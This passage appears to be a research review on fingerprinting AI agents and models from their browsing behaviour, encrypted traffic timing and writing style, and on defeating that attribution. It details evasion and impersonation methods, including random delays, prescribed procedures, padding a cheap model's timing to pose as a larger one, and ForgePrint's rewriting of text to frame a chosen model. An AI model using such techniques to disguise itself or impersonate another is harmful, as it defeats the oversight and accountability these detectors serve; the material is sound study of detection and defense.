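Averages can be misleading, as the results for Qwen3.5-27B show. A classifier trained and tested on the second Wikipedia set identified the model with an F1 of 0.97. A classifier trained on the first Wikipedia set had an F1 of only 0.02 for the model on the second, even though both sets asked for facts from the same encyclopedia.

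Changing the harness lowered the classifier's performance the most. The researchers ran six of the models again in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot. A classifier trained and tested on the same harness scored about 0.8, but one trained on one harness and tested on the other did no better than guessing. A model therefore doesn't browse the same way in every harness.

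Training on a mixture solves much of this problem if the mixture includes the kinds of visits the classifier will later have to label. With visits from both harnesses in the training data, macro F1 recovered to between 0.74 and 0.81. Pooling the two task sets on each site brought it back to between 0.71 and 0.81. A shop could collect such a mixture for its own pages fairly cheaply, since the commercial models in the main experiment cost $2,890 to run and a third of the training visits gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them. But it can't collect examples from a private harness that only the fraudster has.

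The same problem affects products. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioral classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser features raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but this may not work outside the laboratory. Those features mostly reflected the computers on which the agents ran, and the same few computers supplied both the training and the test visits, whereas customers will run Claude for Chrome on thousands of different computers.

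Part of the harness's influence comes from the software that drives the browser. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) studied Claude controlling Chrome through Playwright, a tool that many harnesses use. Playwright doesn't produce the continuous pointer and scroll-wheel signals of a physical mouse. Even when the researchers replayed recordings of real cursor movements through it, their classifiers still recognized every agent session. The classifiers were separating agents from people and simple bots, not one agent from another, but the clue they relied on came from Playwright and would presumably be there with any model.

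A classifier that uses timing might recognize the servers running a model instead of the model itself, because a model's pauses depend on those servers. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran three models on two different serving programs, trained a classifier on data from one program and tested it on data from the other. Macro F1 stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84, so the classifier hadn't merely learned to recognize the serving program. They didn't vary the servers' processors or location, either of which could also change the pauses.

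### Agents missing from the training data

All the results so far are for a closed set. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, the AUROC was above 0.60 for most models (0.5 is chance). The highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one of the Wikipedia sets.

Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognize when it was in the training data. When it was left out, its AUROC on WebShop was only 0.38, meaning the classifier usually rated its visits as more familiar than those of the models it had trained on. A classifier can therefore mistake a new model for a known one even if it would easily recognize that model after training on it.

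Products can be misidentified too. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) tested the published FP-Agent classifier on their own agent, using six browser setups with ordinary automated input. The classifier most often labeled the agent as Manus in five setups and as Browser Use in the sixth. Neither product had made any of the visits, and the agent wasn't trying to imitate either, so a shop that trusted these labels would have blamed the wrong product.

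Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't recognize new agents as new. They suggest adding each new agent to the training data. This helps with agents that the shop can buy or download, but not with a fraudster's private tool.

### Comparison with a commercial detector

Wang and colleagues also tested the seven agents against Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. They turned on the free plan's two controls for AI bots and sent the agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus and the other six finished their tasks, while FP-Agent recognized all seven.

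This comparison favors FP-Agent, which was trained on about 800 visits from each of these agents to the same site, whereas Cloudflare's controls have to work on any site without special preparation. The test also covered only Cloudflare's free plan, not its paid detection. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. Some agents can also sign their requests, but the rest give a detector of this kind little information to identify them by.

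Fayolle and colleagues got a similar result with Cloudflare's free tools. Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw all got through, and so did cURL, a simple download program that sends its name in its headers. The researchers concluded from their logs that the free bot filter blocked only traffic from known data centers, while most of their visits came from a university network. The filter did stop Browser Use in its stealth mode, which is meant to avoid detection, because that mode sent its visits through internet addresses already on Cloudflare's blacklist.

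### Random delays and prescribed procedures

An operator who wants to keep websites from recognizing an agent's model could try to disrupt the agent's habits. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the most informative features measured timing, such as how much the pauses varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. The researchers therefore added a random delay between actions, and macro F1 fell sharply. When they trained a new classifier on delayed visits, most of the accuracy came back.

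An example with invented numbers shows why random delays offer little protection. Suppose model A pauses for 2 seconds on average and model B for 2.5 seconds. The operator adds a random delay of up to 5 seconds before every action, which raises the averages to 4.5 and 5 seconds. A classifier trained on the old averages fails because both models now look too slow, but the averages still differ by half a second. The added delays have a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds, so over 100 pauses the standard deviation of their average is only about 0.14 seconds, and a classifier trained on the new averages can usually tell the models apart.

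Delays also don't change the agent's choices. After retraining, the classifier relied more on where the agent clicked, how many of its clicks were on links, and how often it pressed keys such as Enter or Tab.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to standardize those choices as well. They told the agents to begin with one short search, inspect the results in order, check the requirements on each product page, avoid going back, take one action at a time and stop after choosing. This test was much smaller than the main experiment and used only four models, one set of shopping tasks and the Browser Use harness.

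| Training data | Macro F1 with the original instructions | Macro F1 with the prescribed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Prescribed procedure | Not tested | 0.96 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The original classifier was much less accurate when the models followed the procedure, but a new classifier trained on that behavior could tell them apart at least as well as before. The models evidently carried out the same instructions in different ways. The researchers didn't test a harness that enforces the procedure by setting the timing and click positions itself. Such a harness might leave much less variation between models.

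Retraining worked because the researchers had many altered visits and knew which model had made each one. A shop can produce such visits for a commercial agent if it knows what the operator changed. If the operator keeps the change secret or alters it every week, the shop's training data may always be out of date.

Both tests measure evasion. A drop in macro F1 doesn't show whether the misidentified visits were spread across all the other candidate models or attributed mostly to one. Neither test had a specific model to impersonate, so neither provides a target success rate.

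### Imitating another agent

No published experiment appears to test whether one browsing agent can pass for another. In the imitation experiments on websites, agents imitate people. Choudhary and colleagues replayed human cursor movements, and Nilforushan and colleagues gave their agent human-like input, after which the FP-Agent classifier labelled its visits as human. Deliberate changes can therefore push a visit into a chosen category, but "human" is a broad category, and the students in it varied much more in their typing than any agent did. An agent imitating Manus would have to match one particular set of habits.

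Kang and colleagues discuss an adversary who knows that the site examines four layers of evidence but not which features it uses. They argue that copying only some layers would make the layers inconsistent with each other. However, this adversary too is an agent posing as a person, and they leave the experiment to future work.

Anyone can download and run Browser Use, so an impersonator hardly needs to imitate it. Closed products are harder to copy because the imitator has to reproduce their habits from outside. Some of those habits look simple, such as pasting text instead of typing it, and instructions alone can sometimes change them. When Wang and colleagues asked the agents in the forum task to type instead of paste, Claude switched to pressing keys, but the other agents kept to their usual methods. Other habits depend on details that are easy to get wrong. The source code of Browser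 Use sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the website recorded gaps of about 5 milliseconds and holds of about 10, probably because the browser processed the key presses in batches. An imitator who copied the settings into different software might not produce the same trace.

The shop could test this by building an imitator of agent A, sending it to the site and counting how often the classifier identifies it as A. It could then add those visits to the training data under their true label and see whether the imitator still succeeds. This would measure how often one imitator passes for A, but the fraudster may have built a better one.

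## Experiments on encrypted traffic: packet sizes and token timing

An observer on the path between a user and a hosted agent can see only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets. That observer could be an internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. The shop isn't on that path, so it can't observe this traffic. A customer of a model service can also time the answers it pays for.

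### How streaming and tool calls shape the traffic

A language model produces one token at a time, and most services send each token as soon as it is ready. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "Sure, there is a". If each token travels in its own packet, an observer who subtracts the fixed overhead gets the sizes 6, 6, 3 and 2, which are the lengths of the words with their punctuation and spaces. The gap before each packet depends mostly on how long the model took to compute the token. Consecutive packets in the same direction form a burst.

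Tool calls interrupt this stream. When Zhang and colleagues recorded an agent generating an image, they saw text, then a pause, then a large burst when the image arrived. An agent that drew diagrams described the layout, called an outside service once and then sent nothing for a long time. These tools ran on the provider's servers, so an observer near the user saw the pause but not the call.

An agent that runs on the user's own computer exposes more. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic from the Claude Code harness working with a DeepSeek model. When the agent fetched a web page, the traffic showed the computer looking up the site's address and downloading the page. When the agent searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model service, because Claude Code leaves the searching to that service.

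### Recognizing task-specific agents

Zhang and colleagues built a classifier called AgentPrint to tell fifty "agents" apart. The agents were the most popular GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store with their own instructions, files and tools. One makes diagrams and another designs tattoos. They all run on OpenAI's platform, so AgentPrint identifies which task-specific application is in use, not which model or which company's product.

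The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, partly by asking the GPT what it could do. A script entered the prompts in a browser while another program recorded the packets, producing 7,311 usable traces. The researchers divided each trace into 1,800 time windows and counted the packets and bytes going each way in every window, giving 7,200 numbers per trace. They then trained a convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that looks for local patterns, to identify the GPT from these numbers.

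| Traffic used | Macro F1, closed set | Macro F1, open set |
|---|---|---|
| Between the user and the agent service | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| Everything the browser sent and received | 0.866 | 0.848 |

Random guessing among fifty would score about 0.02. The second row is higher largely because some GPTs send users to particular outside sites, and the script followed such links half the time. A second classifier sorted the traffic into five kinds of behavior: calling an outside service, analyzing a document, generating an image, redirecting the user, and plain text. The paper gives its macro F1 as 0.924 in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix.

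These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use. The researchers left out GPTs with no special tools, chose prompts that would trigger each GPT's main function, and discarded text-only replies of under 500 characters. A casual question to a diagram maker would reveal much less about which GPT was in use. The open-set data also included only 428 traces from 166 unfamiliar GPTs, whereas the researchers counted 12,432 GPTs with more than a thousand conversations each.

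AgentPrint already had to work against some defenses, because providers had begun to put several tokens in one packet and pad packets to a multiple of a fixed size, such as 32 bytes. Zhang and colleagues discuss stronger defenses, including dummy packets and reshaping the traffic, but say that evaluating them comprehensively remains an open challenge.

It is harder to tell from traffic what an agent is being used for. Li and colleagues tested 13 existing classifiers on 3,114 runs of locally run agents. The best one correctly identified which of five kinds of task an agent was doing 73% of the time. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but only because most runs were harmless. Seven missed more than half of the malicious runs.

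### Naming a model by its rhythm

Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, tested whether the gaps between tokens could identify the model itself. They first ran 16 small open models (1 to 9 billion parameters) on a single graphics card. Each model had its own typical gap, and larger models in the same family were slower. They then received the tokens on another machine on the local network, and finally on one in Sweden while the models stayed in Qatar. The table gives the average gap and its standard deviation in milliseconds for three of the models.

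| Model | Same machine | Local network | Qatar to Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 5.7 | 57 ± 101 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 7.0 ± 0.6 | 7.3 ± 6.0 | 124 ± 184 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 9.9 ± 0.7 | 10.3 ± 6.9 | 176 ± 306 |

Over the internet, the variation was larger than the differences between models, and a neural network trained on the raw sizes and gaps memorized its training data. The researchers got better results by computing 36 features for each half-second of traffic, such as the packet rate, the regularity of the gaps and the correlation between size and timing. They fed these to a network that reads sequences in both directions. It identified most of the 16 models with F1 scores above 0.85, but often confused the Phi models with one another.

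They repeated the test on ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, using each company's website. The classifier's weighted F1, which counts common classes more heavily than macro F1 does, was 0.85 on traffic from another day, 0.74 from another country and 0.71 through a VPN. In many of its errors, the classifier confused models from the same company. That may be because related models behave alike, but it would also happen if the classifier had partly learned to recognize each company's servers and website.

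### What goes into a gap

The model's size and design account for part of each gap, but a smaller model isn't always much faster. One Granite model with 3 billion parameters took 7.2 milliseconds per token, almost as long as another with 8 billion.

Hardware can affect token timing more than the model does. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the same models on a CPU instead of a GPU, the average gap between tokens rose from 3–10 milliseconds to 20–140 milliseconds. They suggest recalibrating the classifier whenever the hardware changes, but an outside observer may not know when that happens.

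A model's speed also depends on how a company runs it. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements of models with weights compressed to four bits. Compression made one 14-billion-parameter model 2.12 times as fast when the server was processing few requests at once. For a 12-billion-parameter model on a server processing 256 requests at once, the gain was only 2%. So the same model can have quite different gaps between tokens depending on its compression and how busy the server is.

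Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. The service sends the accepted tokens together, so predictable text arrives in larger groups. The timing of the output therefore depends on the question as well as the model. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) uses packet sizes to work out which of a fixed set of questions a user asked. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), an observer could tell from timing whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones, catching half the cases with no false alarms.

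Services also differ in how they pack tokens into packets. According to *NetEcho* (2025), the Gemini, Claude and GPT chatbots deliberately combine tokens and pad the packets, while DeepSeek's API sends one to three tokens per packet without deliberate obfuscation. A fingerprint recorded on a company's website may therefore fail to identify the same model when it is reached through an API.

Network distance has less effect than one might expect. If a token leaves at time *t*ᵢ and its journey takes a fixed time *l* plus a random amount *ε*ᵢ, the gap at the receiving end is

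(*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ) + (*ε*ᵢ₊₁ − *ε*ᵢ)

The fixed delay *l* cancels out, and the random part averages out over a long reply. Yet the average gap in the Qatar test grew by a factor of 13 to 21, depending on the model. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions, but a more likely cause is that the relay service they used to reach the server was putting over a dozen tokens in each packet.

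Random variation still harms classifiers that rely on individual gaps. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested this on classifiers that recognize websites by adding up to 20 milliseconds of random delay to each gap. One timing-based classifier's score fell from about 0.96 to 0.79, and another's fell to about 0.30.

### Bursts are more revealing than gaps

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, repeating each prompt 100 times. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average recall across the models), and with 92.2% when there were twenty models. They then used a smaller sample, and prompts the classifier hadn't seen, to test which features mattered.

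| Features | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% | |
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

Timing added nothing once the classifier had the other features, even though the researchers ran the models on their own server, away from most of the timing variation on the internet. The classifier distinguished two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base, with recalls of 100% and 96.7%. These models should take about the same time to compute a token, so the classifier probably relied on differences in what they wrote or how the server packed the text into packets.

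The size of the smallest burst in a reply may act as a label for the model. It hardly varied for any one model, but took eight different values across the ten. Pouryousef and colleagues suspect that the server was adding records that differed between models. For example, if each message included the model's name, a longer name would make a larger packet. The classifier would then be relying on a label that a dishonest seller could easily copy.

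Wrapping each request in extra instructions cut identification accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut it to between 75% and 89%. The classifier in these tests had been trained on traffic without these changes. Retraining may restore most of the lost accuracy, as it did when Lugoloobi and colleagues added delays between an agent's actions on a web page and then retrained their classifier.

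### How well padding works

Services pad and reshape traffic mainly to hide what users are talking about. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested three such defenses against an observer trying to spot conversations on a chosen topic, and none came close to hiding the topic. It measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect detector. Random padding lowered this from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%.

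Pouryousef and colleagues note that defenses such as padding, dummy packets and traffic shaping can use more bandwidth, slow the service down or make it less convenient, but they don't measure these effects.

A service could hide the gaps by sending packets at fixed intervals, but a token that was ready early would have to wait for the next packet. *Whisper Leak* favors injecting fake packets at random times instead, because that doesn't delay the tokens and providers can usually spare the bandwidth.

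*NetEcho* points out that a model company's padding may not protect an application's users. The application may receive a padded stream and pass it on to them without padding, so an observer of that connection can see the original pattern.

### Slowing down is easier than speeding up

None of these experiments had one model or agent pose as another. Alhazbi and colleagues consider a reseller who secretly passes on a commercial model's answers, but they assume the reseller won't disguise the timing because delays would make the service worse. Any estimate of how well an impersonator would do therefore relies on reasoning rather than test results.

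Suppose a seller wants a small model that takes 4 milliseconds per token to pass for a larger one that takes 7 (these figures are invented). The seller's server can hold each token until the larger model would have sent it, so the customer sees the larger model's pace. This short delay hardly makes the service worse for a customer who already expects that pace.

Imitating a faster model is harder. If the seller's model takes 10 milliseconds per token, it will be 1.5 seconds behind the 7-millisecond model by the end of a 500-token reply. The server could wait 1.5 seconds before sending anything and then stream at the right pace. The gaps between tokens would match, but a customer could notice the late first token, unless the model being imitated also pauses to reason before it answers. The seller could also buy faster hardware or compress the model.

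Cheap models are usually smaller and faster than the ones they replace, so a dishonest seller usually only has to slow a model down, which is easier than speeding one up. Timing may catch a seller who hasn't added delays, but it is weak evidence against one who has.

The closest experiment on slowing down responses is *Mirage* (2026), a defense for servers that keep earlier computations in memory. Such a server answers a repeated prompt sooner, which can reveal that somebody else has already sent it. *Mirage* delays the quick answers to make them look like slow ones. A classifier then tries to tell the delayed answers from the slow ones using the wait for the first token and every gap between tokens after it. *Mirage* reports success even on the model whose quick and slow answers were easiest to tell apart before the defense (AUROC 0.98). But the quick and slow answers came from the same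 model and contained the same text, which made the imitation much easier than copying another model.

Agents can also use their tools to produce delays of a chosen length. *SkillWatermark* (2026) planted a recognizable pattern in an agent's encrypted traffic by having it wait two seconds and run four web searches before answering. Asking the model to delay its answer worked less well because the model generated extra reasoning while it waited, which changed the size of the bursts. An impersonator who used prompts to match one traffic feature could lose the match on another in the same way.

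Copying one of the GPTs in the AgentPrint study might be easier, since anyone can build another on the same platform and give it similar tools. A seller of model access controls the server and can therefore copy the other service's packet format and timing. But packet sizes also depend on the words, which the customer can read, so even with perfect timing the seller's model would have to write like the one it imitates.

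## Experiments on writing style: naming the model, then forging its style

Padding and delays can disguise the size and timing of a model's answer in transit, but the recipient must still be able to read it. A customer of a model service could compare the answers it receives with samples from known models, and the shop could do the same with the delivery notes its visitor left. Most studies of writing style use text that models wrote for ordinary tasks, although a customer can also send queries chosen to tell models apart.

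### How a classifier learns a model's habits

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, sent the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), so the topic of a response couldn't reveal which model wrote it. They collected 11,000 responses from each model and used 10,000 to train a classifier and 1,000 to test it.

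The classifier starts from an embedding model, a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers added a final layer with one output for each of the five candidates, then trained the network to give the highest output to the model that had written the text. It identified 97.1% of the test responses correctly, where guessing would score 20%. The researchers themselves were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

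To find out which habits helped identify the model, Sun and colleagues removed some information from the responses and trained a new classifier on what remained.

| Information left in the responses | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
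| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in word choice. A much simpler classifier that only weighed single words and pairs of words was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT favored "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favored "according to" and "based on". Very common words also helped, because Claude used "the", "and" and "of" less often than the others. Formatting differed too, as ChatGPT tended to put key points in bold under headers and Claude tended to write plain lists. The first token of a response alone gave an accuracy of about 50%.

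Simple instructions don't remove these habits. In a test on four smaller open models, asking for plain text without formatting lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and a limit of 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the five chat models' responses. Accuracy was still 91.4% on paraphrases and 91.8% on Chinese translations, but fell to 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. The models evidently differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it. But for each of these tests, the researchers trained a new classifier on text altered in the same way, which a shop may not have.

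Short notes are another difficulty for the shop. The classifier's accuracy improved with longer text up to about 256 tokens, far more than most people write to a courier. To get that much text, the shop would have to pool notes from several orders and assume that one visitor wrote them all.

### Scoring a text by its likelihood

A classifier like this one learns the differences between the candidates. A likelihood method instead calculates how probable the text would be if a particular model had written it, much as the shop did with clicks. This method suits language models well because they generate text by assigning a probability to every possible next token.

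Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, test a text against a model A without training anything. They feed the text to A one token at a time and record the probability that A gave to each token that actually came next. The average surprise, which they call log-perplexity, is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)

where *y*ₙ is the *n*th of *N* tokens. From the same probabilities they compute the entropy, which is what this average would be if A had picked the tokens itself. If A wrote the text, the two numbers get closer together as the text gets longer.

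Suppose that A always chooses between two words, with probabilities of 75% and 25% (invented figures again). A's own text then averages 0.75 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.56 nats of surprise per word. If another model chose the same words 60% and 40% of the time, its text would average about 0.73 nats under A. That gap of 0.17 is easy to detect over a few pages, though hard to detect in a single sentence.

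Radvand and colleagues prove that the probabilities of a false accusation and of a miss both fall exponentially as the text gets longer, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones.

The guarantee only covers sources whose text differs from A's in average surprise. Suppose A uses three words 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and another source uses the first two equally often and never the third. The average surprise is 1.04 nats in both cases, so the test can't separate them, although counting words would reveal the difference. A forger who could compute A's probabilities would only need to match this average to pass the test.

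In one experiment, four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen) each wrote 300-token continuations of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia paragraphs. For each model, the authorship test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to it. The test missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts, but no more than 4% of any other model's. Llama 3 was harder to recognize, presumably because its predecessor, Llama 2, was among the alternatives.

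Sun and colleagues found the same weakness. Their classifier was right only 59.8% of the time when choosing among four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A text may therefore be good evidence of which company's model wrote it but weaker evidence of the specific model.

The training-free test also needs A's token probabilities, which some companies, including Anthropic, don't provide. An outsider can estimate them by asking the model to continue the same text many times. With 1,000 samples, the results were nearly as good as with exact probabilities in most settings, but checking one suspicious text this way takes many queries.

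### New versions and new subjects

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes text by likelihood without needing the candidate models' own probabilities. Its method, ATLAS, starts with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trains a separate small add-on to help it predict text from each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). ATLAS attributes a new text to the family whose add-on predicts it best. For each token, a family scores 1 if its add-on gave that token the highest probability and less if another add-on did better. Scores stay between 0 and 1, so a few unusual words can't decide the result.

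The researchers trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions from each family, using news, Wikipedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. They then tested it on the three newer versions, on patents and Stack Exchange posts, and on patents and posts from the newer versions. The table compares it with the method of Sun and colleagues, trained on the same texts. Guessing would score 20%.

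| What changed between training and testing | ATLAS | Sun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Subject | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Model version | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Subject and model version | 74.3% | 65.3% |

A near-perfect score on familiar text is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier will do after the next release. Ko and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier relies on whatever happens to separate the candidates in its training data, such as a phrase that the next version drops, while an add-on has to learn how a family writes in general. Their results fit this explanation. Even so, at 74.3% accuracy, each family is wrongly blamed for about 6% of the other families' texts on average, which is too many to support an accusation based on one text.

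Anything that predicts Claude's text well can also generate similar text, so a good likelihood detector could help a forger.

### Models that resemble each other without trying

A classifier can also misidentify a model because it was trained on another model's text. Companies and researchers often train a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", a practice known as distillation. Ko and colleagues tested six students whose developers had disclosed the teacher. With add-ons for only GPT, Claude and Gemini, ATLAS attributed between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to that student's teacher.

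They then tested ATLAS on seven widely used models with no reported teacher. It attributed 85% of Kimi-K2.6's texts and 94% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These resemblances don't prove distillation, because ATLAS could attribute texts to only three families. It could also reject a text if none of the add-ons predicted it better than the plain open model did. It rejected about 70% of the texts from two unrelated models, Falcon and Granite, but at most 0.4% of the texts from any of the seven. If the shop's classifier knew only the same three families, it would probably attribute a note written by Kimi to Claude, even though nobody had tried to frame Claude.

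Sun and colleagues had earlier found a similar result when they left Grok out of their classifier's training data. The classifier labeled 82.8% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT's.

They also showed that training can move a style from one model to another. A classifier could tell tuned versions of Llama and Gemma apart 96.5% of the time. When they trained the untuned versions of both on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained two copies of Qwen, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Someone who wants a model to write like another could therefore begin by training it on the other's output.

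### Naming the model behind code

Code leaves less room for style than prose because it has to run, but programmers and models still choose how to name variables, arrange functions and handle errors. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) compared several kinds of classifier and reached nearly 90% accuracy in identifying which of twenty models wrote a JavaScript program, where guessing would score 5%. One classifier was CodeT5, a model trained on code, with a classification layer replacing its text-generating half. According to *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), an earlier CodeT5 classifier correctly identified which of five models wrote a C program 95.4% of the time.

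These results matter for coding agents because the files they write often outlast all other records of the session. A developer who receives a suspicious program may have nothing else to examine. Attribution from code alone still assumes that nobody edited the code to look like another model's.

### How ForgePrint forges a style

Yuan and colleagues dropped that assumption for prose. Their method, ForgePrint, rewrites a finished text so that classifiers attribute it to a chosen model. Unlike watermark forgery, which reproduces a deliberately planted pattern, this requires imitating a model's writing habits, which nobody has fully catalogued.

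The researchers used summaries because different models' summaries of the same document can convey much the same information. Small, inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, which the researchers call simply Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT, summarized news articles, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. The four models give twelve ordered pairs of a true author and a model to frame.

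In the threat model, the attacker knows which model wrote a summary and which one to frame. It can collect its own labeled summaries and train its own classifier on them, but it never sees or queries the classifiers that will judge the result. Those classifiers receive only the text, without server logs or signatures. The researchers built two collections with no documents in common, one for the attacker and one to train the judging classifiers.

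The researchers trained four judges for each kind of document: three neural networks and a simple classifier based on word frequencies. On unaltered summaries, the judges were right 85.9% of the time on average, ranging from 96.6% on scientific papers to 75.9% on chats. The researchers kept the judges separate because those trained on one kind of document did poorly on others. Judges trained on scientific papers, with "human" as a fifth label, were right on only 28% of chat summaries.

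ForgePrint begins by working out how two models' styles differ. For each pair, a language model compared summaries of the same news articles and proposed instructions for turning one style into the other. To make GPT's text look like Gemini's, for instance, the instructions included splitting long sentences, adding "this" and "also", using verbs such as "stated" and "believes", and using contractions. The researchers kept an instruction only if it raised the margin

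*m* = *p*(*T*) − max *p*(*y*), over all labels *y* other than *T*

where *p* is the probability that the attacker's own classifier gives to each label and *T* is the model to frame.

Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, then used these instructions and a few examples to write five versions of each summary, from lightly to heavily edited. The attacker's classifier picked the version with the highest margin. On news, the judges wrongly named the target 54.1% of the time, compared with 35.8% when Gemma 4 had only the examples.

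Finally, the researchers trained a much smaller, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to do the rewriting in one step. It learned first to copy the best versions, then to prefer them over the worst. In the last stage it learned from its own attempts, which the researchers ranked by factual accuracy and then by margin. Its success on news rose from 45.3% to 63.9% and then to 70.2% over these stages. The finished rewriter needs only the summary and the names of the two models.

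In one example, a Grok summary about two young footballers was rewritten in Gemini's style. The new version replaced two long sentences with four short ones, opened with a general statement about the club's plans, and dropped the detail that one player was known for a 40-yard free kick. Three of the four judges attributed it to Gemini.

### Why evasion scores hide the difference

Across the four kinds of document, the judges named the chosen target in 60.8% of cases, compared with 33.1% for Planner TST, the best earlier method. Planner TST has a language model read eight of the target's summaries, draft a plan of the style and rewrite the text to fit. The table also includes DIPPER, a paraphrasing program that gets no information about which model to imitate.

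| Method | Evasion | Target success rate | Share of evasions that hit the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER | 61.3% | 20.4% | 33% |
| Planner TST | 75.2% | 33.1% | 44% |
| ForgePrint | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |

ForgePrint is only modestly better than Planner TST at evasion. But any wrong attribution counts as evasion, so a method can score well just by damaging the original style, as DIPPER does. The researchers scored each DIPPER paraphrase against all three possible targets, so exactly a third of its evasions necessarily matched the target. ForgePrint scores higher mainly because its text is attributed to the model the forger meant to imitate.

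The attacker's classifier used the same design, RoBERTa, as one of the judges, which might have given the attacker an unfair advantage. Without that judge, the success rate on news was still 68.1%. Different classifiers trained on different documents seem to learn to recognize many of the same writing habits, so a forger who practices against one classifier can fool another.

The earlier example of fraud assumed that imitators succeed 60% of the time. For short summaries, that assumption now looks realistic.

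Pooling several texts could make a shop more likely to blame A wrongly if it relies on a majority vote. Suppose its forty delivery notes all came from one source and judges attributed them at the same rates as these summaries. If A wrote the notes, the judges would attribute about 34 of them to A. If a forger wrote them, the judges would still attribute about 24 to A, which is a majority. A shop that compared the count with A's usual record would notice about ten fewer matches than expected, but the forger could narrow this gap by discarding any note that its own classifier didn't attribute to A.

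### Where the forgery works badly

Success depended much more on which model the forger imitated than on which model had written the text. Claude was the hardest to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three models. The rate for Claude ranged from 70% on news to 5% on scientific papers.

Formatting may explain part of this. Yuan and colleagues print an example in which Claude's summary of a physics paper has a heading, numbered points and bullets. ForgePrint's instructions came only from news summaries, and the rewriter could produce at most 256 tokens, which may be too few for a summary with that formatting. If so, a forger could easily fix the problem by learning from scientific papers and allowing longer rewrites.

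Rewrites that failed to imitate the target model often still hid the true author. On scientific papers, one judge attributed 651 of 1,167 failed rewrites to an unrelated third model and the other 516 to the true author.

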